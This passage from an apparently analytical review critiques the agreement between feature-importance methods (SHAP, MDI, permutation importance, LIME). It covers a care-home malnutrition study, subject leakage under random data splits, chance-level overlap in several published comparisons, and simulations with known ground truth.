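SHAP and MDA were the closest pair in the study, and Di Martino and colleagues took this as further support for the explanations because the two are "the most reliable and unbiased methods" in the literature. They assume this reliability without testing it, and the agreement doesn't establish it, since two methods can agree because they share a bias. Agreement would also be a strange reason to rank SHAP and MDA above MDI, which shares 3.67 of its top five features with each of them.

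The study faults MDI for favouring features with many distinct values, but SHAP can do this too, so the premise is doubtful. Besides running the simulation described earlier, Loecher added an irrelevant passenger ID to Titanic survival data. Both MDI and SHAP gave the ID substantial importance, while permutation importance did not. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) treats the bias as a known problem and proposes a version of SHAP that reduces it.

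Permutation importance and interventional SHAP also both extrapolate when features are correlated, a problem Borgonovo and colleagues attribute to SHAP in general. In the malnutrition data, fat mass index and body water are correlated at −0.91, so shuffling either one produces many combinations of values unlike those of anyone in the facility.

The choice of rows may also have made the MDA and SHAP rankings more similar. With a 70/30 split, MDA was computed mostly on training rows, where it reflects what the fitted model uses, as SHAP does. The MDA ranking could differ more from SHAP's on residents the model had never seen. It's also slightly inconsistent to fault MDI for relying on training data when MDA largely relied on it too.

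The study attributes LIME's weaker agreement to noise from averaging many local approximations. Noise probably contributes, but LIME also ranks the number of chronic illnesses higher than the other methods do in every boosted model, which looks more like a systematic difference in what LIME measures. In both boosted models with body composition, only LIME places this feature in the top five. In the two without body composition, LIME ranks it first in one and second in the other, while the other methods rank it third or lower.

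### BMI, fat mass and the two kinds of ensemble

Body measurements other than BMI appeared more often in the top-five lists for the random forest than in those for the boosted models. In the forest, fat mass index was in the top five under all four methods, and metabolic rate and body water appeared in most of the lists. In the two boosted models, body measurements other than BMI filled only 5 of the 40 top-five places.

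Di Martino and colleagues suggested that this happens because a forest's independent trees spread importance across correlated features, such as BMI and fat mass index, while boosting may give most of it to one of them.

*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* supports the boosting half of this account. It simulated five equally important features with correlations of 0.9. In a single boosted model, the leading feature's share of the group's SHAP importance grew with the number of trees. When the researchers averaged independently trained models with the same total number of trees, the share stayed flat.

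The malnutrition results fit the account only in part. LightGBM's MDI ranking puts fat mass index second and metabolic rate fourth, so importance is hardly concentrated on BMI. In the simulation, which feature ranked first was arbitrary, but BMI also ranked first in the forest under every method, so it may be the strongest predictor of the group. The study of simulated galaxies found the opposite pattern. With one forest and two boosted models per dataset, each with its own tuned settings, differences between the models could come from either the ensemble type or the settings. Retraining the boosted models with different seeds would at least show whether BMI always ranks first.

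### Accuracy on people the models had not seen

The results so far show which features the models rely on. Whether that reliance is justified depends on how well the models predict, and the estimate of their accuracy depends heavily on how the study split its data.

The main accuracy figures come from ten random splits, with 70% of the rows used for training and 30% for testing. With about 38 weekly rows per resident, nearly every resident would have weeks in both the training and test sets. The study calls these predictions "subject-independent", which is confusing because only its other test separates residents. That test left out one resident at a time, trained on the rest and predicted the missing resident's weeks. Only residents with at least 26 weeks of data were tested this way, which left 30 to test without body composition data and 21 with it.

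The table compares the better models' results with those of some simple rules, which can be calculated from the study's list of each resident's labels.

| | Without body composition | With body composition |
|---|---|---|
| Models, random row splits (median) | 88–92% | 93–95% |
| Predict each resident's usual label | 91% | about 95% |
| Models, whole resident held out (median) | 71–76% | 75–80% |
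| Always predict "normal", same residents (median) | 89% | 100% |
| Always predict "normal", same residents (mean) | 65% | 70% |

The accuracy of the random forest without body composition fell from 92.2% to 71%. For most models, the difference between the two schemes was not statistically significant, but the tests had little power to detect one because they compared ten accuracies from random splits with 30 or fewer from individual residents, and the residents' accuracies ranged from 0 to 100%.

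Median accuracy per resident is an awkward measure because 29 of the 42 residents had a label that never changed. Always predicting "normal" is either completely right or completely wrong for these residents, and most of them were normal, so this rule has a higher median than the models. Its mean is much lower, so the comparison doesn't prove that the models learned nothing. But the held-out medians provide no evidence that the models beat a constant guess on new residents.

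The second row of the table shows that a rule using only a person's identity to predict their usual label would be about as accurate as the models were under random splits.

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) explains how a model can exploit this. For example, two healthy people might walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed would be a poor guide to whether a fifth person has the disease. But if the training set includes a random nine of each person's ten recordings, the model can identify the person in the remaining recording by their speed and give the diagnosis it learned for them, with 100% accuracy.

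They found the same effect with random forests trained to recognise activities such as walking and sitting from real phone-sensor data. With two people, the error was 2% under random row splits and 27% when they held out a whole person. With 30 people, the errors were about 2% and 7–9%, respectively. Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026), in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, report similar inflation in a depression classifier trained on brain recordings from 63 people.

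The malnutrition models may have done something similar, though this is an inference from the study's features and rankings, not something it tests. Age, sex, MMSE, physical activity, illnesses and treatments hardly changed for a given resident within a trial period, and together they would identify most of the 42 people. In the boosted models without body composition, these six features fill 34 of the 40 places in the top-five lists.

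When the study held out whole residents, each type of model misclassified every week for at least one person. These failures mostly involved the same six residents, who were labelled normal throughout and account for 299 of the 1,599 rows. Under random splits, a forest with 92.2% accuracy makes only about 125 errors per 1,599 rows, so it must have classified more than half of these six residents' weeks correctly when it had trained on their other weeks.

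Di Martino and colleagues explained the six failures differently. Most of these residents had clinical scores between 24 and 25, just above the malnutrition threshold of 23.5, so their profiles may really resemble those of people at risk. Both explanations could be true. Age and cognitive decline are also established risk factors, and cereal, protein and fruit intake differed little between the two groups, so a model that could not recognise any individual might still give more weight to the resident features.

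Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) report a close parallel in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*. They predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease symptoms from voice recordings, also using repeated records from 42 people. R² fell from 0.105 with random row splits to −0.037, worse than predicting the average, when they held out whole people. Age had the largest mean absolute SHAP value, 0.805 against 0.453 for the next feature. Because age differs between people but barely changes within one person's records, they concluded that the apparent skill came largely from identifying individual patients. However, their SHAP values came from a linear model trained with whole people held out, so using them to explain the model with inflated accuracy is also an inference.

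*Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* describes a direct test for this problem. The analyst shuffles the diagnoses between people, giving all of a person's rows the same new diagnosis, and retrains the model with random row splits. Any accuracy above chance must then come from recognising people. The published test assumes one label per person, so it would need to be modified for the 13 residents whose status changed. The malnutrition study does not report any such test.

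Little argues in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* that holding out whole people leaves an important problem unsolved. The right split also depends on the purpose. A care facility mostly monitors residents it already knows, and for that use Saeb and colleagues recommend training on a person's earlier records and testing on later ones. Random splits don't match this either, because the model can train on the weeks just before and after the one it predicts, usually with the same monthly label. The 88–92% is therefore probably too high even for current residents.

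If the models did recognise individual residents, the importance rankings would still describe the models correctly. A forest that identifies residents by age, sex and MMSE relies on those three features, so methods that measure reliance should rank them highly. Strong agreement between SHAP and MDA would therefore be expected, but a clinician would learn almost nothing from it about what causes malnutrition.

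### The clinical check

Di Martino and colleagues also asked whether the direction of each feature's effect made medical sense. They plotted how the predictions changed with each leading feature under SHAP and LIME, then compared the trends with the medical literature and the views of a specialist. This check excluded MDI and MDA because they don't show direction.

Many of the trends made sense. In the random forest, a BMI below 18.5, the clinical threshold for underweight, raised the predicted risk by about 20 percentage points, and a BMI in the overweight range lowered it by up to 15. Scores in the range for mild cognitive impairment raised the risk by up to 15 points. The study concluded that the relationships were clinically aligned and that the models' reasoning was largely "human-like".

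Some trends reflect the particular residents studied more than general medical patterns. Predicted risk dropped between the ages of 86 and 90 and then rose again. According to the study, this was due to a cluster of well-nourished residents of that age, with 3.7 normal rows for each at-risk row, compared with about 2 among younger residents. Having more than four chronic illnesses lowered the predicted risk. Almost all the at-risk rows came from women, and the few others came from one elderly man, so the effect of sex depends on very few people.

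The check is also easier to pass because the labels came from the MNA-SF, which itself scores BMI, mobility and cognitive problems. BMI, physical activity and MMSE should therefore be useful to a model trained to predict those labels, and clinicians who use the questionnaire should find that result familiar.

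## Agreement across other datasets and models

The malnutrition study covers six models from one care facility. Other researchers have compared feature rankings on about two dozen datasets, with subjects ranging from software defects to breast cancer. Some apply several ranking methods to one trained model, which tests whether the ranking depends on the method. Others apply one method to several models, which tests whether models trained with different algorithms rely on the same features. The same dataset can show strong agreement in one test and weak agreement in the other.

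### SHAP and permutation importance

Rajbahadur and colleagues made the largest comparison, using models that predict which parts of a software project contain defects. They surveyed 29 earlier software engineering papers that ranked features and found that only four gave a reason for their choice of method. The choice can matter. One team used logistic regression coefficients to argue that network measures of a file strongly predict defects, while another used a different importance score to argue that the relationship is negligible. Readers couldn't tell whether the data or the methods caused the conflict.

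Rajbahadur and colleagues started with 101 software projects and kept 18 that met their data requirements. An automated procedure removed correlated and redundant features, leaving 6 to 13 of the original 15 to 38. They compared a random forest, XGBoost, a single decision tree, regularised logistic regression and a neural network. Each ranking combines 100 fits to resampled data and can contain ties.

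SHAP and permutation importance agreed strongly. The median Jaccard index for the top three ranks was above 0.75 on 16 of the 18 datasets. Kendall's tau was above 0.6 for every model and dataset except the random forest on one project, and it never fell below 0.5. Two random top-three lists would average a Jaccard index of 0.15 with 13 features and 0.37 with six. Tied ranks can raise these chance levels, but probably not enough to explain the agreement.

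The design favoured agreement, though. Removing correlated features eliminated one of the main reasons the two methods divide credit differently. Combining 100 fits reduced the influence of quirks in any single model, and both methods used the training rows. An analyst with one model and several overlapping body measurements is less likely to see such close agreement. In the employee-turnover study, which had 52 columns, permutation importance shared only three or four of its top ten features with SHAP. Rajbahadur and colleagues themselves say it would be an overstatement to call the two methods interchangeable.

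In *A global machine learning framework for classifying national CO2 emission levels*, Khawaja and Shaikh (2026) trained models to classify countries as low, medium or high emitters per person, using eight economic and political features. They report enough detail to check the agreement feature by feature. The table gives each feature's rank, with its score in brackets.

| Feature | XGBoost, permutation | XGBoost, SHAP | Forest, permutation | Forest, SHAP |
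|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | 1 (0.123) | 1 (0.534) | 2 (0.081) | 1 (0.098) |
| Urban population growth | 2 (0.081) | 2 (0.366) | 1 (0.101) | 2 (0.093) |
| Environmental taxes | 3 (0.039) | 3 (0.291) | 3 (0.033) | 3 (0.048) |
| Rule of law | 4 (0.002) | 5 (0.128) | 8 (−0.006) | 4 (0.047) |
| Trade openness | 6= (0.000) | 4 (0.139) | 6 (0.006) | 5 (0.021) |
| Labour force participation | 6= (0.000) | 6 (0.059) | 5 (0.009) | 6 (0.014) |
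| Fixed capital formation | 5 (0.001) | 7 (0.042) | 4 (0.011) | 8 (0.006) |
| GDP growth | 8 (−0.002) | 8 (0.024) | 7 (0.000) | 7 (0.008) |

For both models, SHAP and permutation importance have the same top three features, which would happen once in 56 times with two random rankings of eight features. At $k=5$, they share four features for XGBoost but only three for the random forest, which is no better than the 3.1 expected by chance.

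The permutation importance scores drop sharply after the third feature, so the order of the other five means little. The forest's SHAP scores don't drop there, because rule of law (0.047) almost ties with environmental taxes (0.048). Yet rule of law ranks last under permutation importance, with a slightly negative score. Its correlation with government effectiveness is 0.91, so the model predicts almost as well when only one of them is shuffled. Khawaja and Shaikh also measured permutation importance on countries the model hadn't seen, where a feature can influence predictions without improving them.

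The paper describes the ranking as stable across importance methods, citing a Spearman correlation of 0.88 between permutation importance and SHAP for XGBoost. It doesn't report the correlation for the forest, which is 0.57 when calculated from the paper's scores.

### Built-in scores and MDI

Rajbahadur and colleagues also compared SHAP and permutation importance with the importance score built into each model's software. The table below gives the category that each median falls into. The columns for top-three overlap use the Jaccard categories given earlier, where "medium" means 0.50 to 0.75. For tau, "weak" means up to 0.3 and "strong" means above 0.6.

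| Model | Built-in score | Same top feature | Top-three overlap | Kendall's tau | Top-three overlap after feature selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Out-of-bag permutation importance | High | Medium | Strong | Large |
| XGBoost | Number of splits on the feature | High | Medium | Strong | Large |
| Single tree | Total loss reduction from splits | Low | Medium | Weak | Large |
| Logistic regression | t-statistic of the coefficient | High | Small | Weak | Medium |
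| Neural network | Absolute network weights | Low | Small | Moderate | Medium |

The two tree ensembles have the best results, but neither of their built-in scores is MDI. The forest's score is a form of permutation importance, so its agreement with permutation importance is partly agreement between two versions of the same method. XGBoost's score is the number of splits on each feature, regardless of how much each split helped.

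Only the single tree's score resembles MDI, and it agreed weakly with SHAP and permutation importance across the whole ranking. This result may not carry over to ensembles, because a single tree can assign most of the importance to whichever feature it splits on first. A forest would partly average out this effect. None of the other studies considered here compares an MDI ranking with another method's ranking on real data. The main overlap count for MDI and SHAP on tree ensembles is therefore still the malnutrition study's average of 3.67 shared features out of five.

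### Why feature selection raises agreement

The last column of the table shows the effect of adding correlation-based feature selection, which keeps features that are strongly related to the outcome but only weakly related to each other. With this step, the top-three overlap rose by one category for all five models, but the category for the top feature improved only for the single tree. SHAP and permutation importance, which had already agreed on most datasets, now had a large overlap on all of them.

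Rajbahadur and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing feature interactions. They found two to eight interacting features in every dataset using Friedman's H-statistic, which measures how far a model's predictions depart from a sum of separate feature effects. They also argue, with support from a simulation, that interactions disturb the built-in scores but not SHAP or permutation importance.

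That argument is too general, since the product $x_1x_2$ in the earlier worked example was enough to give SHAP and permutation importance different top features. The selection procedure is also based on each feature's own relationship with the outcome rather than on interactions, so it would tend to discard a feature that matters only in combination with another.

A simpler explanation for at least part of the improvement is that fewer features were left to rank. The number of features strongly affects how much agreement to expect by chance, but Rajbahadur and colleagues don't report how many remained.

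| Features remaining | Average Jaccard index of two random top-three lists |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1.00 |

With four features left, two random rankings would reach "medium" overlap on average. Some of the improvement may still be real, because removing overlapping features should help the methods agree. Removing the same number of features at random and measuring how much the overlap rises would be a useful control.

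### SHAP and LIME

Krishna and colleagues compared explanations of single predictions. They trained a random forest and a gradient-boosted model, each with 50 trees, on the COMPAS data and on German credit data. For these models they could compare only LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, because their other four methods need gradients, which trees don't provide.

Krishna and colleagues ran KernelSHAP and LIME with enough samples for the results to stabilize. For COMPAS, KernelSHAP used all 128 subsets of the seven features, so its Shapley values had no sampling error. LIME used 3,000 altered copies per prediction. Disagreement between the two methods is therefore unlikely to be mostly sampling noise. The level of disagreement was similar for the random forest and the boosted model. Krishna and colleagues also suggested that disagreement may increase with model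 complexity, because it was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

These results don't apply directly to global rankings. Suppose method A scores age 5 and income 1 for one person, and age 1 and income 2 for another. Method B gives the same scores with the two people swapped. The methods disagree about the top feature for both people, but both rank age first globally, with an average score of 3 against 1.5 for income.

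Two methods can also order the features identically for every person but produce different global rankings. Suppose both methods give age a score of 2 and income a score of 1 for two people. For a third person, A gives age 1 and income 2, while B gives age 1 and income 5. When the scores are averaged over all three people, A ranks age first and B ranks income first. Averaging can cancel random differences between explanations, but it can also let a few large scores decide the ranking.

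In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) trained random forests on four public datasets. They explained the forests with LIME and a similar local surrogate method, three ways of computing SHAP values, and TreeInterpreter, which follows a prediction down each tree and credits each split's feature with the change in the average outcome. All six methods explain single predictions, but the overlaps are whole numbers out of ten, which suggests that the researchers combined each method's explanations into one ranking per dataset.

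On the German credit data, LIME shared six of its top ten features with the SHAP methods. This version of the data has 23 features, so two random top-ten lists would share 4.3 features on average, and six or more about 16% of the time. All three SHAP methods had the same top ten, so LIME's overlap with them counts as a single result.

On the Adult Income data, some methods shared 90% of their top ten features. That dataset has only 11 features, so any two top-ten lists must share at least nine, and the 90% overlap is no evidence of agreement.

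On the heart disease data, which have 13 features, the SHAP methods and TreeInterpreter chose the same ten. Two random lists of ten would match completely once in 286 times. KernelSHAP and TreeInterpreter also put the ten features in the same order, while LIME's order differed from that of the other methods. On the cervical cancer data, which have 35 features, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP again shared all ten, whereas two random lists would share 2.9 on average.

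Much of this agreement is among the three SHAP methods, which all estimate Shapley values. It suggests that the calculations are sound, but it is weak evidence of shared reliance, because a bias in the Shapley approach would affect all three. Agreement with TreeInterpreter is more informative, although TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP both use the structure of the trees.

LIME agreed with SHAP much more closely in a study of eye movements. In *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models*, Ay Gul (2026) predicted which of nine directions a person was looking in from electrical signals recorded around the eyes. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the SHAP and LIME rankings of 31 features.

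| Model | SHAP–LIME correlation |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.83 |
| CatBoost (a gradient boosting library) | 0.81 |
| XGBoost | 0.72 |
| Single decision tree | 0.24 |

The feature rankings correlate highly for all three ensembles, but these features make high correlations easier to reach. Many are near-copies of each other, such as the mean, median and quartiles of the same signal over a tenth of a second. These amplitude measures are highly informative, and the two mean amplitudes alone were enough to classify every sample correctly. Measures of variability, such as the standard deviation, contributed little. If two methods both ranked 15 useful features above 16 useless ones but ordered each group at random, their Spearman correlation would average 0.75. Most of the observed agreement could therefore come from separating useful features from useless ones.

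Ay Gul takes the single tree's low correlation as a sign of unstable explanations. Another likely cause is that the tree uses only a few of the 31 features. The rest would have SHAP scores of exactly zero, while LIME would still give them small, partly random weights, so much of the correlation would depend on features the tree never uses.

The same study also shuffled some of the important features. Shuffling the most influential one cut the single tree's F1 score, a measure of classification performance, by 0.49. The largest drop was 0.0015 for XGBoost and 0.0008 for CatBoost. The random forest showed no measurable drop, so a permutation ranking would tie all of its tested features. Ay Gul attributes this to redundant features, since the model can use the median when the mean is shuffled. The high SHAP–LIME agreement for the forest therefore shows that the model uses amplitude in general,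 but not that it needs any particular measure of it.

### How practitioners deal with disagreement

Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and finance companies. All of them used explanation methods regularly, and 22 said they almost always applied several to the same prediction. Twenty-one (84%) had often met some form of disagreement. They described it in terms close to the match counts:

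- 21 counted a different set of top features, usually among the top five to ten
- 19 counted a different direction of effect
- 18 counted a different order among the top features
- 16 counted a change in the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score.

Almost all of them (24) said that the scores themselves are not directly comparable between methods.

In a separate online study, 25 academics and industry practitioners each compared five pairs of explanations for a neural network's predictions on the COMPAS data. In 68% of responses, they said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. According to an appendix, the researchers picked the example with the highest rank correlation for each pair of methods, which would mean that typical examples show more disagreement.

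Participants who saw a disagreement were asked which explanation they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient×Input, a method for neural networks, in only 7%. A third of their reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recent it was. Another third were that one explanation better matched the participant's intuition. In 23% of cases, participants said that LIME and SHAP are better suited to tabular data.

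Fourteen participants said they encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two would measure how faithfully each explanation reflects the model. The study's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, is 12 of these 14 people. The sample is small and both parts of the research concern single predictions, but the answers give no evidence that practitioners have a better procedure for global rankings.

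### One method applied to several models

*Explainable machine learning for breast cancer prediction in resource-constrained settings* (Bamodu, Nezam and Chung, 2026) examines whether different tree ensembles use the same features. It ranks 30 measurements of cell nuclei by SHAP for XGBoost, LightGBM and a random forest. The measurements include the average size and shape of the nuclei in a sample and "worst" values, which are averages over the three largest nuclei.

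All three models had the same top three features: worst perimeter, worst concave points and worst area. The chance of two random rankings having the same top three is 1 in 4,060. Bamodu and colleagues also reported Spearman correlations over XGBoost's top 15 features, and concluded that the two boosted models are more similar to each other than either is to the forest. Counting matches in their table leads to a different conclusion.

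| Pair of models | Reported correlation | Shared features in top five | Shared by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost and LightGBM | 0.86 | 3 | 0.83 |
| XGBoost and random forest | 0.82 | 3 | 0.83 |
| Random forest and LightGBM | 0.67 | 5 | 0.83 |

The pair with the lowest correlation is the only one with identical top fives. The correlation is low mainly because of features further down, such as mean area, which is ninth for the forest and 19th for LightGBM. The correlation also leaves out the forest's sixth and seventh features, because they aren't in XGBoost's top 15. The reported values appear to use positions in the full list of 30. Re-ranking just the 15 features gives 0.90, 0.83 and 0.78, which are closer together than the reported values.

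Bamodu and colleagues argue that features important to several models are more likely to reflect real biology. Agreement between models rules out some artifacts of a single algorithm, but all three models were trained on the same 455 samples, so they could all have picked up patterns peculiar to those samples. Perimeter, area and radius also measure much the same thing, so another accurate model could rely on radius instead.

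In the emissions study, the random forest and XGBoost had the same top five features under SHAP, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Under permutation importance, the correlation between the two models was 0.71. For the forest alone, the correlation between SHAP and permutation importance was 0.57, so switching methods on the forest changed the ranking more than switching models under SHAP. An analyst who saw only the 0.95 could easily overestimate how similar the ranking would be under another method.

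Rajbahadur and colleagues compared the built-in scores of their five models, so the model and the method changed together. No dataset had the same top feature in all five models, and the top-three overlap ranged from 0 to 0.40. This overlap counts a feature only if all five lists include it, so the lists abc, abd, acd, bcd and abc have an overlap of 0 even though every pair shares at least two features. The result is a good reason not to compare built-in scores across models, but it doesn't show whether the models or the scores caused the differences.

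### The results side by side

The table covers the tree ensembles in these studies. Chance levels assume independent random rankings without ties.

| Study | Features | Models | Rankings compared | Measure | Result | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajbahadur and colleagues | 6–13 | Five types, including forest and XGBoost | SHAP and permutation | Jaccard, $k=3$ | Above 0.75 on 16 of 18 datasets | 0.15–0.37 |
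| Rajbahadur and colleagues | 6–13 | Forest, XGBoost | Built-in score and SHAP or permutation | Jaccard, $k=3$ | Median 0.50–0.75 | 0.15–0.37 |
| Krishna and colleagues | 7 (COMPAS) | Forest, boosted trees | LIME and KernelSHAP, single predictions | Feature agreement, $k=5$ | Similar for both models | 0.71 |
| Ayad and colleagues | 23 (German credit) | Forest | LIME and SHAP | Shared, $k=10$ | 6 | 4.3 |
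| Ayad and colleagues | 13 (heart disease) | Forest | SHAP and TreeInterpreter | Shared, $k=10$ | 10 | 7.7 |
| Ay Gul | 31 | Forest, CatBoost, XGBoost | SHAP and LIME | Spearman | 0.83, 0.81, 0.72 | 0 |
| Khawaja and Shaikh | 8 | XGBoost | SHAP and permutation | Shared, $k=5$ | 4 | 3.1 |
| Khawaja and Shaikh | 8 | Forest | SHAP and permutation | Shared, $k=5$ | 3 | 3.1 |
| Khawaja and Shaikh | 8 | Forest and XGBoost | SHAP on both models | Shared, $k=5$ | 5 | 3.1 |
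| Bamodu and colleagues | 30 | Forest, XGBoost, LightGBM | SHAP on each pair of models | Shared, $k=5$ | 3, 3, 5 | 0.8 |

When a few features dominate, methods and models tend to agree on those features and disagree on lower-ranked ones, as in the emissions and breast cancer data. SHAP and permutation importance agree best after analysts remove correlated features. LIME's agreement with other methods is harder to predict. Its rankings differed from those of the other methods in the malnutrition study and on the German credit data, but agreed well with SHAP's on the eye-movement data, where the useful features were easy to tell from the useless ones.

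Published agreement may also be higher than typical agreement, because analysts can choose which $k$, model and pair of methods to report. In the emissions study, the forest's overlap is perfect at $k=3$ and at chance level at $k=5$, and the correlation is 0.88 for one model and 0.57 for the other. Four methods give six pairs, and if all four ranked ten features at random, an average of 0.6 pairs would share at least four of their top five features. An analyst who reported only the best pair would therefore often show high agreement by chance.

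The choice of which predictions to explain can have a similar effect. Ay Gul computed LIME explanations only for selected samples that the models had classified correctly. In the emissions study, LIME weights were smaller and more even for misclassified cases than for correct ones, which would make the feature rankings for misclassified cases less certain.

Selection can also happen before anyone writes a paper. Applied studies usually present a second method as support for the first, and many participants in the online study preferred explanations that matched their intuition. If an analyst drops the less intuitive of two conflicting rankings, the disagreement goes unreported. None of these studies measured how often this happens. Researchers could limit the problem by choosing the methods, models and values of $k$ in advance and reporting results for every pair of methods.

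## Simulated data in which the important features are known

In a simulation, the researcher writes the rule that generates the outcome and so knows which features matter. If two rankings share four of their top five features, the researcher can check whether those four are the right ones, which isn't possible with real data. This check can show that two methods agree with each other but are both wrong.

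A feature ranking can accurately describe the rule that generated the data or the model fitted to those data. A ranking that puts a noise feature first may be correct about the model but wrong about the data, as with models trained on shuffled outcomes. Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, points out that unless the model matches the data perfectly, any importance score will be biased as a description of either the model or the data.

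Whether a ranking is wrong also depends on its purpose. In the simulations in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, permutation importance scored correlated predictors higher than their coefficients in the generating model would suggest. The paper doesn't call this a bias outright, because in genetics a cluster of correlated markers can help locate the one that matters.

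### Five signals, six noise features

Rajbahadur and colleagues simulated 1,500 rows with 11 independent features. Six were noise, three of them normally distributed and three uniform. The other five, all standard normal, determined a score:

$$s=20x_1+10x_2+5x_3+2.5x_4+0.5x_5$$

They used a logistic function to turn the score into a probability, then drew a yes-or-no outcome from that probability. They trained the same five types of model as in their study of software defects and ranked the features by SHAP, permutation importance and each model's built-in importance score.

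Every method correctly ranked $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, in that order, for every model. But the test was easy because the signal features are independent, share one distribution and have additive effects on the score, which is close to the case where theory predicts the same order from every method. Each of the top three weights is also twice the next one, so there are no near-ties that would make the order harder to recover.

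They next added three products, $x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3$, to the score. SHAP and permutation importance still had the same top feature and the same top three. The built-in scores of the five models had zero overlap in both the top feature and the top three. They base their argument that interactions disturb only the built-in scores on this simulation.

The two results aren't comparable, though. SHAP and permutation importance ranked the features of the same model, while the built-in scores came from five different models, as in the comparison on real data. One unusual model can reduce that five-way overlap to zero. A fairer test would compare each built-in score with SHAP on the same model, but the paper reports this only for the data without interactions.

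The product terms also seem too small to take the overlap from 1 to 0. Each has a weight of 1, while $x_1$ still has a weight of 20. Together the products contribute 3 of the 534.5 units of variance in the new score, or less than 0.6%, and they change its sign in only 1 or 2% of rows. Perhaps the simulated interactions were stronger than in the printed formula, or something else made the built-in scores unstable.

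By the same arithmetic, the correct top three should still be $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. SHAP and permutation importance probably found them, but the paper reports only that their lists matched, and two identical wrong lists would also have an overlap of 1.

### A disputable answer key

Ayad and colleagues used 24 simulated datasets with two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and 1,000 rows each. In half, the outcome followed the XOR rule, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds, so a prediction needs both features. In the other half, it followed a NOT rule that depends only on $X_1$. The correlation between the features was 0, 0.1, 0.9 or 1, and the share of outcomes flipped at random was 0%, 25% or 50%.

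The three versions of SHAP gave nearly the same explanations, but those explanations were the furthest from the stated truth. This would clearly show that methods can agree and still be wrong if the stated truth were sound, but it has several problems.

For NOT, the paper sets the true importance of $X_1$ to 1 and that of $X_2$ to its correlation with $X_1$. For the datasets without flipped outcomes, the next table compares $X_2$'s share of the total true importance with its share of MDI in the fitted models.

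| Correlation | Stated truth | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.51 |

The decision tree gets every prediction right without using $X_2$. At a correlation of 0.9, a method that correctly showed $X_2$ as unused would still differ from the stated ground truth by 0.47, because the ground truth measures association with the outcome in the data, while the explanations describe the tree.

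Ayad and colleagues treat the two XOR features as equally important and criticise SHAP for ranking $X_1$ higher. But they list the features' means as 0 for $X_1$ and 1 for $X_2$. If the rule depends on whether each feature is positive, $X_2$ is positive in 84% of rows and $X_1$ in only half. With uncorrelated features, the mean absolute SHAP values of a perfect XOR model would then be 0.37 for $X_1$ and 0.13 for $X_2$. Ranking $X_1$ higher would be correct, because the sign of $X_2$ is usually easy to guess.

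The paper also multiplies the true importance by the share of flipped outcomes, so each XOR feature has an importance of 0.125 when 25% of outcomes are flipped and 0.25 when 50% are. But importance should fall as noise increases. When half the outcomes are flipped at random, the features provide no information about them, so the true importance of both is zero.

LIME gave the two features similar importance under both rules. This matches the stated true importances for XOR, but so would any method that always split the credit evenly. For NOT, LIME overrated $X_2$. The noise-free decision trees didn't use $X_2$ at all, so any sizeable weight LIME gave it for those trees is an error about the model as well as the data. This is better evidence against LIME than SHAP's distances from the stated importances are against SHAP.

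Top-k overlap means little when there are only two features. At $k=2$ the overlap is always perfect, and at $k=1$ two random rankings match half the time. If the simulation gives both features equal importance, there is also no single correct top feature.

### Why noise features with many values get credit

Simulations give clearer evidence about the bias that MDI and SHAP share towards features with many distinct values.

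In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (2007), Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues designed the 120-row, five-feature simulation that Loecher later used for SHAP. Over 1,000 runs with no real signal, MDI showed the bias strongly. Permutation importance averaged close to zero for every feature, as it should, but its scores varied more for features with many categories, so such a feature could still rank first by chance in a single run.

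They traced the problem to two sources. The first is how a tree chooses splits. A feature with two categories can divide the rows in only one way, while a continuous feature with 120 distinct values can divide them at 119 thresholds, and a feature with 20 categories can divide them in 524,287 ways if the software considers every grouping. The tree keeps the split that looks best on the training rows, and the best of many useless splits usually looks better than a single useless one. The second source is bootstrap sampling with replacement, which produces a preference for features with many categories even in forests whose trees choose splits without this bias.

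Deeper trees make the bias worse. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* that a split can never increase impurity on the training rows. Every further split on a noise feature therefore adds to its MDI or leaves it unchanged. If all the features are noise and the tree grows until its leaves are pure, their MDI scores add up to the whole variance of the outcome.

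They also proved a limit on the total MDI of the noise features, $G_0$. For trees with at least $m$ rows per leaf and a depth of at most $d$, grown on $n$ rows and $p$ features,

$$E\bigl[\max_T G_0(T)\bigr]\le C\,\frac{d\,\log(np)}{m}$$

where $C$ is a constant and the maximum is over all such trees. The proof assumes that the noise features are independent of the relevant ones and of each other. The limit falls in proportion to leaf size, which matches their simulations, where the MDI of noise features dropped sharply as the minimum leaf size rose from 1 to 50. The usual advice for random forests is to grow deep trees with small leaves, where the bias is greatest.

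SHAP's bias is less obvious because SHAP doesn't use the outcomes directly. The outcomes affect SHAP values through the leaf predictions, which are averages of training outcomes. If a tree splits on a noise feature, its predictions differ between the two sides of the split, and SHAP attributes the difference to that feature.

### An example with patient numbers

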